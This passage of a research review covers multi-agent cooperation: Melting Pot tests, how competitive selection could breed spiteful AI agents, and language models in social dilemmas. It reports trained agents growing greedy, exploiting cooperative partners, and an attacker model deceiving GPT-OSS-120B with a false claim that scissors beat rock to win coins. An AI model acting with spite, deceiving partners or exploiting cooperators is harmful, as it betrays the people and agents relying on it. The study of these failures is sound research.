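The experiment therefore does not show that the benefit came from the partners' irrationality. A varied pool of sensible policies might have given the agents the same reason to work out whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues also report cooperation only between learners that trained together, so it is unclear how these agents would do with a competent partner they had not trained with.

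### Melting Pot

DeepMind built Melting Pot, the source of Villin and colleagues' cooking game, to test agents with strangers in many kinds of game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates each test into two parts. The substrate is the physical game, including its map and rules, and researchers may train their agents in it for as long as they like. The background population is a set of other agents that the trained agents meet only during testing.

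Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to one facing a company that makes self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in two modes. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the strangers. This tests whether their way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to other agents' conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test.

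To build the background population, the designers reward agents for particular behaviours and use short scripts to combine these behaviours. In the game Clean Up, players harvest berries that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One background agent, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.

The first release had about 85 tests in 21 substrates. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in groups for a billion steps per agent, using three learning algorithms. With each algorithm, they trained a selfish version, which maximised its own reward, and a prosocial version, which maximised the group's average.

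Many agents did well with their training group and poorly in the tests. In versions of the stag hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, two of the three prosocial agents scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but closer to a random agent in the tests. They had learned only how to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. An earlier paper, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), had warned that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their co-players.

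Selfish agents could also depend too much on their group. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well together, but groups made up of copies of a single agent did badly because some agents had specialised and needed others to do the rest of the work.

Prosocial agents did worse overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than random. The strangers also earned more, on average, when they played with prosocial agents. A designer who cares about everyone's reward might therefore accept some exploitation.

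The results changed in the second release, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 tests. Prosocial agents now did best in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, though they still did worse overall. Agapiou and colleagues had also changed the networks and training settings, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal in the stag hunt. They warn against treating their results as a final ranking of the algorithms.

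Melting Pot's scores can mislead because they are relative, with the worst agent set to 0 and the best to 1. The best is usually an agent trained directly on the test. The researchers call it an exploiter, but it is used for comparison, not as a hostile partner. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the others appeared to do well, though none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking tests, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks, while the trained agents obstructed them.

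None of the agents in these experiments trained with deliberately bad partners, so the experiments measure the problem more than the remedy. Later methods vary the training partners more. One of them, RPM, draws partners from a ranked pool of policies. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) describes it as the state of the art in self-play for this kind of test.

### How competition might select for spite

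A defector harms its partner in order to gain something. A spiteful agent will pay to cause the harm. In a two-player game, agent *i* is spiteful if it maximises

r_i − α · r_j, with α > 0

where r_i is its own reward, r_j is its partner's, and α is how many of its own points it would give up to take one from its partner. At α = 0.2, it would pay up to 20 points to make its partner lose 100.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, defines spite more broadly. It counts any agent that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes agents that are vengeful or hostile towards a particular group. A constant α describes only general ill will, while a vengeful agent's α would rise after its partner had wronged it.

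The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several ways training could produce spite. An agent might learn it by imitating vengeful people, or by generalising badly from situations where punishment was useful. Spite might also work as a commitment, as in the game of chicken, where others give way to a player they believe is willing to crash. This works only if the others have some idea of the agent's preferences.

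The argument about competition is the most relevant to multi-agent training. If designers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. Suppose they score each of n agents by its lead over the average of the rest. Each agent then maximises

r_i − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

This is spite with a weight of α = 1/(n − 1) towards every other agent, so α is 1 with two agents and 0.1 with eleven.

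In a zero-sum game, r_j = −r_i, so a spiteful agent's objective, r_i − α · r_j, equals (1 + α) · r_i. Spiteful and selfish agents therefore play identically, and the training rewards are consistent with either motive. How the agent would behave in a game with shared interests then depends on how its learning generalises.

This is an argument about what training favours, and it includes no measurement of how often spite results. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends selecting agents on absolute performance, rewarding them partly for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum training games where other tasks teach the same skills. It is not confident that these changes would work in an AI system whose goals had already gone wrong. It also acknowledges that competitors might offer worse deals to an agent they believed to be less spiteful, but expects this effect to be fairly small.

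### Would training among spiteful agents help?

Literature searches found no experiment that trains an agent among spiteful partners and checks whether it becomes more retaliatory. The closest is Zhao and colleagues' work on tax policy and related games. Their training method gives the other players an objective proportional to the spite formula, with α equal to 1/λ. This seemed to help the principal deal with hostile players, but they did not measure whether the principal had learned to punish. Villin and colleagues mixed spiteful cooks with generous ones, so their results do not isolate the effect of spite.

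The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that protection and retaliation may be the same thing. For a spiteful partner, cooperating costs 1 point and also gives the agent 2 points that the partner would rather it did not have, a total cost of 1 + 2α. The agent's cooperation is worth 2 + α to the partner, because the agent also pays 1 point for it. The partner therefore cooperates only if

p − q > (1 + 2α) / (2 + α)

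If the agent always returns cooperation (p = 1) and forgives a defection with probability q, the partner keeps cooperating only if q is below (1 − α)/(2 + α). When α is 1 or more, no amount of forgiveness or punishment makes the partner cooperate.

An agent that forgives less does worse with good partners. Suppose two agents each forgive a defection with probability q and otherwise retaliate, and one of them defects by mistake. They then take turns defecting until one forgives, which takes 1/q rounds on average, counting the mistake. In each of those rounds, the pair scores 1 point less than if both had cooperated.

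| Partner's spite, α | Limit on forgiveness, q | Average cost of one mistake between two such agents at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.75 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 3% | 29 points |

An agent trained with mildly spiteful partners would become less forgiving but lose little as a result. If its training partners were very spiteful, it could become so unforgiving that a single mistake would set off a long series of retaliations. An agent could avoid much of this retaliation by adjusting its forgiveness to each partner, provided it could distinguish spite from error.

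*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains each agent to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. An action counts as defection if its predicted probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible actions, which is 12.5% when there are eight. This rule identifies harm but not motive, so a clumsy partner and a spiteful one could look alike.

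Training without bad partners can also produce excessive retaliation. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of agents whose cooperation rests on a threat to defect forever after a single defection. If nobody defects in training, nobody carries out the threat, so training never penalises its harshness. Partners that sometimes err or act spitefully would trigger the punishment and expose the harm it does. Training would then favour milder punishment only if the agent itself did better by forgiving.

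### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with habits learned from human text, which might make them more cooperative than agents that start with random networks. Reasoning does not seem to make them more cooperative. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models cooperated less.

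In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) examined how further reinforcement learning affects these habits. They trained small open models from several families in three games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B, and a game in which players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

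In each round of the third game, Trust-and-Split, each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other player values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more coins than there are in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values it more.

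Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into the learning rule. An action's advantage, A, is how much better its result is than the average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action at time t more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A¹_t. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

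A¹_t + βγ · A²_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} · A¹_k

Here A²_t measures how much the action benefits the partner, the sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently, γ discounts older events, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The term makes actions that benefit the partner more likely when agent 1 has been doing well and less likely when it has been doing badly.

The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents come from ordinary training, and the cooperators come from training on the sum of both players' rewards.

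| Agent | With a cooperator | With a greedy agent | With an Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

With greedy partners, the Advantage Alignment agent earned 8.7 points more than a cooperator and almost as much as another greedy agent. With cooperative partners, it earned 5 points less than a cooperator. In the game with hats, books and balls, it earned 82.0 with a greedy partner, compared with 68.3 for an unconditional cooperator. It also exploited the cooperator in that game, earning 134 to the cooperator's 102.7.

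Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, so these averages mix successes with failures. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split with their own copies, the other six averaged about 46, close to the cooperators' 49.9. A designer could test the runs and discard the greedy ones. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3. Its output became malformed in all three attempts, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it.

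The agents learned this without hostile training partners, by playing against themselves and stored copies of their earlier versions. When Piche and colleagues kept the stored copies but removed the reciprocity term, the agents became greedy in every run. Removing the copies instead ruined cooperation in the game with hats, books and balls but made little difference in the other two games. Past copies alone were not enough, though random policies were in Weis and colleagues' much simpler setting. This may be because some random policies reward cooperation, while copies of an agent that is becoming greedy may reward it little.

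Piche and colleagues also froze agents and trained new ones to exploit them, as others had done with KataGo. In Trust-and-Split, an attacker learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that was set to use little reasoning. The attacker sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up coins. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the attackers learned to cooperate because that earned them more. This is good evidence that these agents are robust, but all the attackers used the same learning method, so a different kind of attacker might still succeed.

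The agents' partners in these tests came from a few training methods or followed simple scripts. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adapts Melting Pot's resident and visitor tests to language models, which would allow a broader check. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tests whether a model recognises its partner by having it play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measure how likely the model thinks it is to be facing a given type of opponent, and how likely the model is to defect. These measurements could help distinguish a model that misjudges its partner from one that judges correctly and defects anyway.
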